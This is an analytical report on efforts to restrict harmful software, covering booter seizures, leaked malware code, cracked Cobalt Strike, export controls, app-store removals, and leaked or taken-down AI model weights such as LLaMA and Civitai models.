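The seized booters did much worse than the total suggests. Only 25 of the 48 seized in December came back. Half of those returned within 19 hours, usually under nearly the same name with a different ending, but the replacement sites attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than the originals. About a quarter of the visitors to seized sites tried more than one, so some already knew of alternatives. New booters also opened, and two large existing booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks booters reported, survived both rounds of seizures.

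All 11 booters seized in May returned, in a median time of 42 hours. Nine of them had already come back once before. The December seizures seem to have driven out the less committed operators and left those who expected to lose their domain names and knew how to replace them. Operators had also begun to move out of reach by registering domains outside the United States. American companies had registered 88% of the domains seized in December but only 69% of those seized in May.

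Booter customers are more like ordinary users than determined ones. Fewer than 3% of their visits to the seized sites came through a public proxy or VPN that would hide their identity. This may explain why a British advertising campaign seems to have worked better than the seizures. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency paid for advertisements telling people in Britain who searched for booters that using one was illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped increasing for six months, while attacks elsewhere kept rising. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, and its effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped.

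### Seizures, arrests and countries that do not cooperate

Police can seize a domain name without knowing who controls it, if the registrar or registry is in a country that will act. To make an arrest, they have to identify the operator and find a country willing to detain them. The November 2026 operation disrupted three malware kits in one week, but it led to no arrests or criminal charges, according to Alexander Martin (2026) in *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year*.

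A jailed operator cannot rebuild a botnet, and courts in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands have jailed people for running booters. But where many sellers offer nearly the same service, the customers of an arrested seller can go to a competitor. The evidence does not show whether arrests or website seizures work better on their own. American prosecutors charged six people at the time of the December 2022 seizures, so the charges may have contributed to the fall in attacks along with the loss of the websites. One operator who was thinking of leaving the business gave both current and future police action as a reason.

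The people behind the largest botnets often live where foreign police cannot arrest them. The original version of Conficker would not run on computers with a Ukrainian keyboard, so some analysts suspected that its author wanted to avoid breaking the law at home. In May 2025 American prosecutors charged Rustam Gallyamov, a Russian living in Moscow, with leading the group that developed Qakbot. They said he kept attacking companies after the FBI's takedown. Russia does not extradite its citizens, so the charges mainly limit where he can travel and make it easier to seize his money abroad.

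Publicly identifying operators can hurt their business even if nobody arrests them. In autumn 2025, somebody published what were said to be the names and personal details of Lumma's core members. Trend Micro reports that Lumma's activity fell markedly afterward and that many customers switched to renting rival malware, including StealC. By its measurements, the exposure did more damage than the earlier seizure of 2,300 domain names. But Lumma's activity was rising again by the week of 20 October.

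German police argue for repeated seizures because anyone who rebuilds a network leaves new leads. They traced StealC's new servers to Virtualine, a hosting company known for ignoring complaints. The FBI had seized Virtualine in October 2026. If StealC returns again, its operators will need another host, and their customers will have lost service twice in 2026. These disruptions could make the business less attractive, but its operators are still free.

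## Leaked and cracked hacking tools

A botnet takedown cuts malware off from its operator's servers, but the operator keeps the source code. If that code leaks, other people can build their own versions and run them from their own servers, so police have no single network to seize. Governments and companies have also tried to control hacking tools themselves, by keeping them secret, screening customers, removing unlicensed copies and requiring export licences.

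### Source code leaks

Zeus was a kit for making banking trojans, programs that steal money through a victim's online bank account. In May 2011 its source code leaked to underground forums, and Virus Bulletin's *Zeus source code leaked* (2011) predicted that malware writers would build on it. eWeek's *Malware With Zeus Bank Fraud Features Discovered in the Wild* (2011) reported that by late August somebody had apparently added parts of Zeus to Ramnit, a computer worm first identified in January 2010.

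Two new kits, ICE IX and Citadel, also grew out of the leak. Sophos reports that both offered customers fixes for bugs in the original code and new features such as video recording. ThreatDown's *The life and death of the ZeuS Trojan* names six variants of Zeus, but at least one, GameOver, may not have come from the leak, since Sophos lists it among the versions that nobody sold publicly. Dell SecureWorks found features of Zeus in nearly every banking trojan since the leak, though developers may have imitated some of those features rather than copied the code.

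Mirai infected cameras, home routers and other connected devices and used them to flood websites with traffic. One of its creators published the source code in September 2016, apparently to make it harder for investigators to prove who was behind it. Three weeks later Mirai botnets attacked Dyn, a company that ran part of the domain name system, and made Twitter, Netflix and other large sites hard to reach. Manos Antonakakis and colleagues, who studied Mirai in 2017, found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure with one another. Three young Americans pleaded guilty in December 2017 to creating Mirai, but by then many other people had the code. Spamhaus, a non-profit that tracks malicious servers, still found 254 servers controlling Mirai in the first half of 2026, and another 594 controlling Aisuru, a newer botnet built on Mirai's code (*Botnet Threat Update*, 2026).

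Babuk was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to restore them. One of its developers leaked the code in September 2021. The leak included a version for ESXi, software that lets one physical server run many virtual ones, so an attack on one machine can disable a large part of a company's network. SentinelOne's *Hypervisor Ransomware* traced ten ransomware families to this version by the first half of 2023. The link to one of them, REvil, is tentative, and REvil was already attacking ESXi three months before the leak.

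Criminals were slow to adopt Babuk's code, and SentinelOne found few signs of reuse before early 2022. The code then gave some groups abilities they had lacked. Conti, a large and well-organised gang, had struggled to get its own ESXi program working and may have used Babuk's code to fix it. Groups with fewer resources changed the code least. Others adapted it, as Trend Micro found with the Cheerscrypt family.

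Defenders can also learn from a leak. Researchers used Babuk's code to release a free decryption tool about two months later, according to SecurityWeek's *Leaked Babuk Code Fuels New Wave of VMware ESXi Ransomware*. But such a tool helps only victims of a particular version of the ransomware, and criminals can change the code to defeat it.

### The Shadow Brokers

The US National Security Agency also lost control of its hacking tools, though it had far more to spend on secrecy than a criminal gang. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some of them and offered to auction others. In April 2017 it released a larger set for free, including EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in how Windows shares files over a network. The NSA had reportedly used EternalBlue for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw.

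The agency reportedly warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, and Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. The fix protected computers against the tool, but many organisations did not install it promptly.

On 12 May a worm called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread ransomware to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted around a third of the National Health Service trusts in England, which cancelled thousands of appointments. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, stopped most of the spread within hours by registering a domain name he had found in the worm's code. WannaCry checked whether that name was active and shut itself down if it was. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for the attack.

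NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military intelligence sent it to Ukrainian companies through an update to a popular accounting program, and it spread to the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and many others. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. Besides the stolen NSA tools, NotPetya used passwords it found on infected machines, which let it reach computers whose owners had installed Microsoft's fix. The stolen tools therefore caused only part of the harm.

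Two NSA workers went to prison for taking secret material home, but prosecutors did not accuse either of them of publishing it, and nobody has publicly identified the Shadow Brokers. Some of the tools may first have got out without being stolen. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using versions of some of them since March 2016, five months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them after observing an attack. If so, the NSA exposed part of its secret by using the tools, and better storage could not have prevented that.

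### Cobalt Strike and its cracked copies

Cobalt Strike is a commercial product for testing a company's defences by imitating what an attacker would do after getting into a network. Testers install a small program on a computer inside the network and control it from a server outside. Criminals need the same abilities, and since the mid-2010s they have used cracked copies, mostly of older versions. The British National Crime Agency says the training guides and videos that come with the legal product let people with little skill or money use it for crime.

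Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) linked ransomware associated with cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries. In 2021 attackers used a cracked copy to break into Ireland's public health service and took over more than 80% of its computer system.

Fortra, which has owned Cobalt Strike since 2020, screens its customers. It even refused to sell a copy to Microsoft, whose investigators wanted to study the program, according to Microsoft's *Inside the fight against hackers who disrupted hospitals and jeopardized lives*. But screening buyers could not stop criminals who already had cracked copies.

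Every Cobalt Strike kit that Fortra sells carries a unique licence number, which also appears in cracked copies. Fortra eventually began working with Microsoft and gave it a list of more than 200 illegitimate numbers linked to 3,500 servers. Investigators could then tell criminals' servers from legitimate testers' servers, which is hard to do from behaviour because both groups use the program in much the same way.

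Microsoft, Fortra and an association of health organisations sued 16 groups whose members they could not name. On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed them to seize domain names and have servers taken offline. The companies relied partly on copyright, since the criminals were using altered copies of their code. Hosting companies already knew how to handle copyright claims. Microsoft seized 153 domain names and sent notices about more than 1,900 internet addresses around the world.

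Within about four months, the number of cracked Cobalt Strike servers that Microsoft detected each day fell by 25% worldwide and by 50% in the United States. Criminals were already moving servers to China and Russia, where hosts were less likely to act on a copyright notice. A Fortra executive told Cybersecurity Dive that the domain names the partnership had seized by 2025 were "generally under U.S. jurisdiction".

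Police joined in during the last week of June 2024, after investigating for more than two and a half years. The National Crime Agency led an operation with forces from six other countries against 690 Cobalt Strike servers at 129 internet providers. They took down some servers directly, and they or private companies warned the providers hosting the others. By the end of the week, 593 of the servers (86%) were offline.

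### How far cracked copies declined

In March 2025 Fortra, which sells Cobalt Strike, announced that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years. Fortra has an interest in showing that criminals no longer rely on its product. Spamhaus, which also helped with the police operation, counted servers independently. The table combines figures from Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2024), the first and second 2025 editions, and the 2026 edition. Sliver is a rival testing tool that anyone can download for free.

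| Period | Cobalt Strike servers | Sliver servers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2023 | 5,628 | 800 |
| January–June 2024 | 3,348 | 665 |
| July–December 2024 | 3,737 | 495 |
| January–June 2025 | 4,107 | 1,177 |
| July–December 2025 | 3,451 | 1,904 |
| January–June 2026 | 1,110 | 3,008 |

These counts do not show an 80% fall by early 2025. Most of the early decline came before the police operation, and the number of Cobalt Strike servers rose by 12% in the six months after it.

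Both sets of figures could still be right. ITPro's *Cobalt Strike abusers have been dealt a hammer blow* explains that Fortra's figure refers to copies seen each day, whereas Spamhaus adds up all the servers it identifies in six months. Suppose criminals set up 20 servers a day and each lasts 30 days. About 600 are then running at any time. If takedowns cut a server's life to six days, only about 120 are running, 80% fewer, but a six-month count still finds about 3,600. Fortra says that servers now last an average of less than a week after detection in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. Censys' *2025 State of the Internet Report* (2025) also found that Cobalt Strike servers were much shorter-lived than those of another tool, Viper.

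Shortening the servers' lives hurts criminals, who have to keep replacing them and may lose access to a victim's network before they can use it. But a reader could easily mistake Fortra's figure for an 80% fall in the number of criminals using the program, which would be a larger achievement.

The large drop in Spamhaus's count of Cobalt Strike servers came only in the first half of 2026. Spamhaus doesn't say whether takedowns caused it or criminals simply changed tools. Sliver gained 1,104 servers while Cobalt Strike lost 2,341, so Sliver could have replaced just under half of the loss. Spamhaus's total count of malicious servers also fell by 30%, which suggests that some of the decline had causes that weren't specific to Cobalt Strike.

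Other trackers saw the shift to rival tools earlier. *2025 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (Penny, Igoe and colleagues, 2025) found that Sliver servers increased during 2024, when Spamhaus's count of them was falling. Results therefore depend heavily on what each organisation can detect. In its *2025 Year in Review*, Recorded Future reports that Cobalt Strike made up about half of its detections of such tools in 2025, a lower share than before, partly because the company had begun to detect more of the competitors.

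### Why several controls worked better than one

Customer screening had not stopped cracked copies from spreading. The police operation took down hundreds of servers in a week, but criminals replaced them. The campaign worked better when Fortra and its partners combined these measures and kept repeating them.

Screening stopped most criminals from getting the current version, so they depended on old copies. Fortra also changed the program to block the methods used to crack earlier versions. It used licence numbers from its sales records to identify illegal servers. It then automated its takedown notices, repeated them until the host acted, and watched for the same copies to reappear. Richard Boscovich, a lawyer at Microsoft, compares cybercriminals to businesspeople who decide that a server is not worth setting up if it will be gone in two or three days.

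Little of this works against Sliver, which is open source, so anyone may copy it and there are no customer lists or licence numbers to check. Hosts can still remove a server used for crime, but investigators have to prove the crime rather than point to an unlicensed copy. Brute Ratel, a commercial rival to Cobalt Strike, was cracked too. The cracked version leaked in 2022, and by late 2024 Brute Ratel had entered Spamhaus's list of the 20 most common kinds of malware.

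The campaign therefore made one convenient tool less dependable, but skilled attackers could still get an equivalent. It probably mattered more to less skilled criminals, who had relied on Cobalt Strike's guides and training videos, though nobody has measured how many gave up and how many switched to other tools. The burden on lawful testers was modest, since they have to pass Fortra's checks and comply with export controls but can still buy the product.

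### Export controls on intrusion software

A decade earlier, governments had tried to control a different group of sellers, companies such as Hacking Team in Italy and Gamma in Britain and Germany that sold spyware to foreign governments. Some of those governments used it against journalists and dissidents. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of states that had earlier agreed limits on encryption exports, added "intrusion software" to its export control list.

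The definition of intrusion software covers software that avoids a device's monitoring tools or defeats its protections, and that either takes or changes data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. The controls apply to the systems and programs that create, deliver or control intrusion software, and to the technical information needed to develop it, but not to the intrusion software itself. A company that sells a system for infecting phones therefore needs a licence, but a traveller carrying an infected phone does not.

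Security researchers objected mostly to the control on technical information. To report a flaw properly, a researcher often has to explain how an attacker could exploit it, and the rule can cover that explanation. The software's maker and the people who help test a fix may be in other countries. Published information was exempt as usual, so the burden fell on researchers who warned a foreign company privately.

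The US Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015. It would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, and officials would normally have refused licences for products that exploited undisclosed flaws. Companies feared that they would need licences even to discuss a flaw with their own foreign employees. Google warned that it might have to apply for thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. The department received more than 260 comments, most of them critical, and did not adopt the proposal. That autumn HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo because Japan's version of the controls was difficult to comply with.

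The United States renegotiated the control with the other Wassenaar members, and in December 2017 they exempted information that people exchange to report flaws or respond to attacks. A new American rule, in effect since March 2022, lets companies export most of these products without a licence but restricts sales to embargoed countries and to many foreign governments. An exporter also needs a licence if it knows that the buyer will use the product to break into a system without permission. The revised rule put less of a burden on researchers, but the United States took more than eight years to bring the control into force after agreeing to it.

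European states applied the 2013 controls sooner, with mixed results. Italy gave Hacking Team a broad export licence in 2015 and withdrew it a year later, after a hacker broke into the company's network and published emails revealing sales to repressive governments. The hacker also leaked the source code of the company's spyware, which other hackers reused. In 2023, after FinFisher had gone bankrupt, German prosecutors charged four of its former managers with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence.

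There is no good evidence that total sales fell. Contracts are usually secret, so nobody has reliable sales figures from before and after 2013. Steven Feldstein and Brian Kot of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace counted at least 74 governments that bought spyware or tools for extracting data from devices between 2011 and 2023. Recorded Future reports that commercial spyware use was still rising in 2025. Sales might have grown faster without the controls, but a licence requirement stops a sale only if officials refuse the licence. Israel, which is not a Wassenaar member but follows its lists, licensed the company NSO to export its Pegasus spyware to governments that then used it against journalists and political opponents.

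## App stores as gatekeepers

Apple and Google make iOS and Android, the operating systems on nearly all smartphones, so they can restrict the phone that runs a program, whereas an export licence restricts the seller. Each company also runs the main app store for its system. Most people never install anything from elsewhere, so the two companies can keep an app from hundreds of millions of people without tracking down copies of it. Several governments have used this power by ordering or pressing them to remove apps.

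### How a phone refuses a program

An iPhone runs only programs with a valid digital signature. The developer computes the signature from the program's contents with a secret key, and the phone checks it against a certificate that Apple issued. If anyone alters the program, the check fails. Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS* describes the usual route onto a phone:

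1. The developer registers with Apple, which verifies the person's or company's real-world identity and issues a certificate.
2. The developer signs the app and submits it to the App Store.
3. Apple reviews the app, using both automated checks and human reviewers.
4. A customer downloads the app, and the phone checks the signature before running any of its code.

Businesses can skip Apple's review for apps they give only to their own staff. The first time such an app runs, the phone checks with Apple's servers that it is allowed. Apple can later revoke the business's certificate, which stops its apps from opening even on phones that already have them. Apple revoked Facebook's certificate in January 2019, after Facebook had used it to distribute an app to the public, including teenagers, whom it paid for data about how they used their phones. The revocation disabled that app and all of Facebook's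 internal iPhone apps, which employees needed for their work.

Removing an app from the store leaves copies already on phones working. Google can go further and delete an app from people's phones, as it did in March 2011 with malware called DroidDream.

Some iPhone owners get round the lock by exploiting a flaw in iOS to remove it, which is called jailbreaking, or by signing an app for their own phone with a free Apple account, though that signature expires after a week. Pirate app stores get round it by misusing business certificates. Apple blocked 2.9 million attempts in a month to install or open apps from unauthorised sources, according to *App Store stopped $2.2B in potentially fraudulent transactions in 2025*, a statement it issued in May 2026. That is equivalent to less than 0.1% of the about four billion apps that customers download from the App Store each month, but nobody knows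 how many other attempts succeeded.

Android apps need signatures too, but developers can create their own keys without anyone's approval. The phone only checks that an update was signed with the same key as the installed version. Android has therefore always allowed sideloading, usually after the user has changed a setting and dismissed a warning. Google still has some control over sideloaded apps through Play Protect, a built-in malware scanner. Google reports that in 2025 the scanner identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside its store. A related feature blocked 266 million attempts to sideload apps that asked for permissions fraudsters often abuse.

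### What the stores reject and what they miss

The newest figures on app review come from the companies themselves, and outsiders cannot check them. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* counts 9.1 million submissions, of which reviewers rejected 2.1 million, or 23%. Developers often submit an app several times, so the number of different apps rejected may be lower. The most common reason for rejection was performance, which covers faults such as crashes and unfinished features. Only about 7% of rejected submissions broke a safety rule.

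Apple also closed 193,035 developer accounts, nearly all for fraud. It closed 333 over export controls and removed 377 apps for the same reason, so Apple enforces some of the government's export controls through its store. Developers appealed 26,305 removals and won 423. Apple explains that most of the removed apps were illegal or fraudulent, but it also decides the appeals.

Google says it kept more than 1.75 million apps that broke its rules out of its store in 2025 and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts, down from 2.36 million and 158,000 in 2024. Google believes its checks are discouraging bad developers from trying. That may be true, but the numbers would also fall if reviewers missed more violations.

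Outsiders can test app review by searching the stores for apps that break the rules. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* identified 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in the App Store that could digitally undress women in photographs, although both companies ban such apps. The researchers uploaded AI-generated pictures of clothed women and asked each app to show the women naked or nearly naked. DreamFace, one of the apps that complied, was rated for ages 9 and up in Apple's store.

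People had downloaded the apps 705 million times, and the apps had earned $117 million, of which Apple and Google take a share. The download figure is a poor measure of how many people made such pictures, because many of the apps were general video generators or face-swapping tools. After seeing the list, Apple removed 28 apps and Google removed 31.

Such apps were still available in April, when the same researchers searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and tested the apps in the top ten results. About 40% could show women naked or scantily clad, according to 404 Media. Campaign for Accountability's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* (2026) describes how the stores also promoted some of the apps, through advertisements and through autocomplete suggestions that led to more of them. Apple removed another 15 apps and Google seven, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify'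 Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*.

Reviewers probably miss these apps because they look at the program, while the harm depends on what the user types and on an AI model running on the developer's server. The developer can change that model after approval without submitting anything new. Better review would help, but the stores also missed apps that the researchers found with obvious search terms.

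### Removals that governments demanded

A store that can remove malware can also remove apps that a government objects to. Apple reported removing 2,045 apps after government demands in 2025. Russia accounted for 1,213 of them, Vietnam for 335 and mainland China for 196. Apple removes an app only in the country that made the demand.

China and Russia have both used app stores to restrict VPNs. China began requiring VPN providers to hold a government licence, and Apple told two American senators that it had removed 674 VPN apps from its Chinese store in 2017. In July 2024, Russia's internet regulator got Apple to remove about 25 VPN apps from the Russian store, including Proton VPN and NordVPN.

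The United States used the same method against TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. A 2024 law barred app stores from distributing or updating TikTok after 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold it, with penalties of up to $5,000 per user. TikTok shut down its American service the evening before the deadline and restored it about half a day later, after Donald Trump, then president-elect, promised not to enforce the law. Apple and Google returned TikTok to their American stores only on 13 February, after the attorney general had assured them in writing that they would not face penalties.

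ICEBlock let people report sightings of US immigration agents to other users nearby. Its developer, Joshua Aaron, said it had more than a million users. Apple removed it from the App Store on 2 October 2025. Attorney General Pam Bondi said the Justice Department had demanded the removal because the app endangered agents. No court had ordered it. Aaron sued federal officials that December, arguing that they had violated his right to free speech by pressuring Apple.

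| Apps removed | People who already had the app | New iPhone users | New Android users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VPNs in China and Russia | Kept it, without updates from the local store | Needed an account registered in another country | Could sideload it from the provider's website, if they could reach it |
| TikTok | Kept it, without updates for almost four weeks | Had no ordinary way to install it | Could sideload it from TikTok's website from early February |
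| ICEBlock | Kept it, without updates | Had no official way to install it | Had no version to install |

Removing TikTok from the app stores had little immediate effect on existing users. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found that traffic to TikTok had recovered to within about 10% of its earlier level while the app was still missing from the stores. TikTok's own brief shutdown, by contrast, had cut off everyone in the country at once, including anyone with a sideloaded copy, because the app doesn't work without its servers.

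VPN apps are more vulnerable to a long removal. Governments keep finding new ways to detect and block VPN traffic, and providers respond by updating their apps, so an old copy gradually becomes less useful. The removals' effect on VPN use is hard to isolate because both governments were also blocking the traffic.

Apple's count of removals understates this kind of pressure. It lists 39 in the United States for 2025, all of them ByteDance apps. It omits ICEBlock, which Apple treated as a breach of its own content rules, even though the attorney general publicly took credit for the removal.

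### Epic Games and the European Union

Developers object that Apple uses its security system to protect its income. Apple has traditionally taken up to 30% of digital purchases made in iPhone apps, and developers who refuse to pay have no other way to reach iPhone owners. In August 2020 Epic Games, which makes the game Fortnite, switched on its own payment system inside the app without Apple's approval. Apple removed Fortnite the same day, and Epic sued. People who already had the game could keep playing the old version but could not get the next season.

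Apple replied that allowing apps from outside its App Store would make iPhones less safe, and the courts largely accepted this. A district judge rejected Epic's federal antitrust claims in 2021, and an appeals court agreed in 2023 that Apple's restrictions served security and privacy. Customers who wanted a more open phone could buy an Android one. But the district judge found that Apple had broken California law by barring developers from telling customers about other ways to pay, and ordered it to stop.

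Apple then allowed links to outside payment pages but charged a 27% commission on purchases made there. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Supreme Court Will Consider Challenge to Contempt Order* (2026) explains that the judge held Apple in contempt for violating both the text and the spirit of the order. In December 2025 the appeals court upheld the contempt finding but rejected a total ban on commissions and told the lower court to set an allowable fee, according to Particle.news' *Epic Asks Supreme Court to Reject Apple Bid*. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026) shows that the justices agreed in June 2026 to hear Apple's appeal, with argument set for 11 January 2027. They will decide only whether a court can punish a company for violating the spirit of an order that does not mention the company's conduct, and Apple will still be able to refuse apps in the United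 States whichever side wins.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act goes further by requiring the largest technology companies, which it calls gatekeepers, to open their systems to competitors. Since March 2024, iPhone owners in the EU have been able to install apps from other stores. Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026) describes how Apple attached new terms to each concession. Developers who wanted to use the alternative stores had to accept a €0.50 fee for each first annual installation beyond a million, so the developer of a free app with two million such installations could have owed €500,000. In April 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the act, fined Apple €500 million for restricting what developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere.

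In July 2026 Apple lost a court challenge to its status as a gatekeeper for iOS and the App Store under EU rules (iClarified, *Apple Loses Challenge to EU Digital Markets Act Gatekeeper Rules*, 2026). In August it announced new terms that it said resolved its disagreements with the European Commission over business terms and alternative distribution (Apple, 2026). Under these terms, in force since 1 October, Apple charges 5% of digital sales in apps from outside its store instead of a fee for each installation. The Commission welcomed the terms and said it would monitor them.

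Every app still needs Apple's approval, wherever it is sold, through a process called notarization. Notarization mainly checks that an app is safe and does what it claims, and is less strict about content than App Store review. In 2025 a rival store offered a notarized pornography app that Apple would not have sold. The same year, Apple cited sanctions rules when it withdrew approval of iTorrent, a BitTorrent app available only through another store. Critics quoted in *New EU App Store Terms to Comply With DMA* (Tsai, 2026) argue that developers should be able to reach iPhone owners without any contract with Apple.

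Browsers also matter here because people can use a program on a website without installing it. *Coalition Urges EU Action on Apple's iOS Browser Rules* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Mozilla, Shopify and others asked the Commission in November to act against Apple's rules for rival browser engines, the software that turns a web page's code into what people see.

### Google begins to check every developer

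Google was tightening its control over app distribution while the EU was making Apple loosen its own. In August 2025, Google announced that certified Android phones would stop installing apps in the normal way unless the developer had registered with Google and proved their identity. Certified phones, which ship with Google's services, make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to a count that The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026) attributes to F-Droid, a store for open-source apps.

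Google's new rules for Android apps took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Google's *Android developer verification* says that this first phase covers only apps from participating stores. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google's new Android sideloading rules are live*, reported that phones were already blocking unregistered apps from other sources also. That report relies partly on a Reddit user's account, so the extent of the blocking is unclear. The worldwide rollout begins in January 2027 with seven distributors, including Google Play and Samsung's store, and will extend to every source of apps over several months.

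People can still install an unregistered app. *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) lists the steps. The user changes a developer setting, confirms that nobody is pressuring them, restarts the phone, waits 24 hours, and then returns to the setting to allow such apps for a week or indefinitely. The wait is meant to disrupt scammers who talk victims through an installation over the phone. Someone with a computer can avoid the wait with the Android Debug Bridge, a developer's tool that installs apps over a cable. Apps installed before the rules took effect keep working, but updating an unregistered one requires one of these methods.

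Google justifies the programme with its own finding that sideloaded sources contain more than 90 times as much malware as Google Play. That is a good reason to worry about sideloading, but not evidence that identity checks will stop the malware. Apple already verifies every developer's identity and still closed more than 192,000 accounts for fraud in 2025. The checks may do more to slow repeat offenders, who will need a new identity each time.

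Opponents fear that registration will hurt small developers. The campaign Keep Android Open says that Google will block every unregistered app with "no opt-out", which is wrong, given the methods above. It also objects, more convincingly, that developers who avoid Google's store must now deal with Google anyway. Among its concessions, Google lets students and hobbyists share an app with up to 50 devices without paying a fee or showing government identification (Pogorelec 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*). Registered apps already account for more than 99% of Android installations, but the remainder could include thousands of unregistered apps with few users each.

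### Why the stores reach most people, and the price

Most people have no reason to leave the official store, which comes with the phone, takes payment and keeps apps up to date. Apple reports an average of 46.6 billion automatic updates a week, compared with 0.7 billion that people start themselves. When a store removes an app, the app's users lose automatic updates they had hardly noticed, and few will read instructions to get them back. Websites such as Hugging Face, and registries of add-ons for AI agents, can also remove what people upload, but they do not control the computers that run the files.

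Determined Android users can install almost anything, and a day's wait will not stop them. On an iPhone, even experts may have trouble running an app that Apple refuses. This makes the iPhone one of the few devices on which a control on copies of software works against skilled people, although they can still buy a cheap Android phone.

The harm to competition is easiest to see in Apple's fees. If developers could easily distribute their apps elsewhere, Apple would have found it much harder to charge 27% on purchases made outside its payment system. Some central control does protect people from malware, but notarization in the EU suggests that Apple could keep much of that protection without running the only store.

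The companies' control also lets governments suppress apps by threatening the companies. On the first day of Russia's parliamentary election in September 2021, Apple and Google removed a voting app made by allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russian officials had reportedly threatened to prosecute the companies' local employees. Android users could still sideload the app, but iPhone users could not. Google's registration scheme could weaken that alternative, because a government will be able to demand that Google cancel the registration of a sideloaded app's developer. Android users would then have to go through the 24-hour process or find a computer, and in the last days of an election many would not manage it in time.

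## Model weights that have leaked or been published

An ordinary computer will run any model weights its owner loads, without the check an iPhone makes before running an app. People who want to restrict weights have therefore had to work through developers, the websites that host the files, and those websites' payment processors. In the cases below, none of these efforts removed a popular model from circulation, though some made models harder for ordinary users to find.

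### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, a DeepLearning.AI article, Meta offered the weights to researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations who asked for access and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on the message board 4chan. The largest model had 65 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. In one comparison, LLaMA had outscored OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 tasks.

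Nobody has publicly identified the person who leaked the weights. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal complained to Meta that its vetting seemed minimal (Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). Stricter vetting might have delayed a leak, but Meta gave every approved researcher a complete copy and relied on all of them to keep it private.

Users soon put copies and download tools on GitHub and Hugging Face, and one proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's own GitHub page, with the stated aim of saving Meta bandwidth. Meta sent takedown notices. On 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a project that helped people download the weights. Meta's agent stated that most or all of the project's forks infringed too, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 projects, far more than a typical notice covers. The torrent kept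 working because it didn't depend on GitHub.

By then programmers were already building on LLaMA. A week after the leak, Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that could run the smaller models on a laptop. For less than $600, Stanford researchers generated 52,000 examples with an OpenAI model and fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on them. The result, Alpaca, followed instructions much better than the original. Academics could apply to Meta for the weights, but the leak let anyone repeat such work. Meta's licence barred academics from passing on the weights, so another group published its chatbot, Vicuna, as a list of differences from LLaMA's weights. Anyone with the leaked file could add the differences and get a working chatbot.

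Meta's restriction stopped determined users for about a week. It probably deterred companies for longer, since a company that sold a product based on leaked weights would have been easy to sue. In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, to the public and allowed most commercial use, so the deterrent lasted less than five months.

### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai is a website for sharing models that generate images and video. Many are small add-ons that adapt a general image model to draw a particular person or style. LA Weekly reports that the site had 23.2 million visits a month by April 2024, and that people used it to make pornographic images of real people without their consent, despite its attempts to moderate content. In May 2025, Civitai's card payment processor decided to stop serving the site from the 23rd because it was uncomfortable with AI-generated explicit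 content.

On 22 May, Civitai announced that it would remove all models and images of real people. It said in *Policy Update* (2025) that it had to do so to continue talks with specialist payment companies. The ban included harmless images, such as those rated PG. Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Tensor.Art, a similar site, then restricted pornographic and celebrity models under the same pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

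Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, University of Zurich researchers who had collected data from Civitai, found that the site deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. Civitai had given uploaders a short time to retrieve their work, and its users were already organising to save copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, some of them using software that copied models in batches. They gave the models names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. Users instead entered a deleted model's name or old address on a separate website, which gave them a link to the new copy.

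404 Media found copies of at most a tenth of the models that Civitai deleted, although there may have been others elsewhere. Anyone who knew about the separate website could still get one of these copies in minutes, but people browsing Civitai would no longer come across the models. That probably reduced the number of people making such images, but nobody has measured by how much.

Card companies got Civitai to remove models after years of criticism had failed to, because Civitai could not easily run a business without card payments. The card companies also had little reason to distinguish harmful models from harmless ones. For example, two of the models that users saved imitated Vladimir Putin, and people might well have wanted those for satire.

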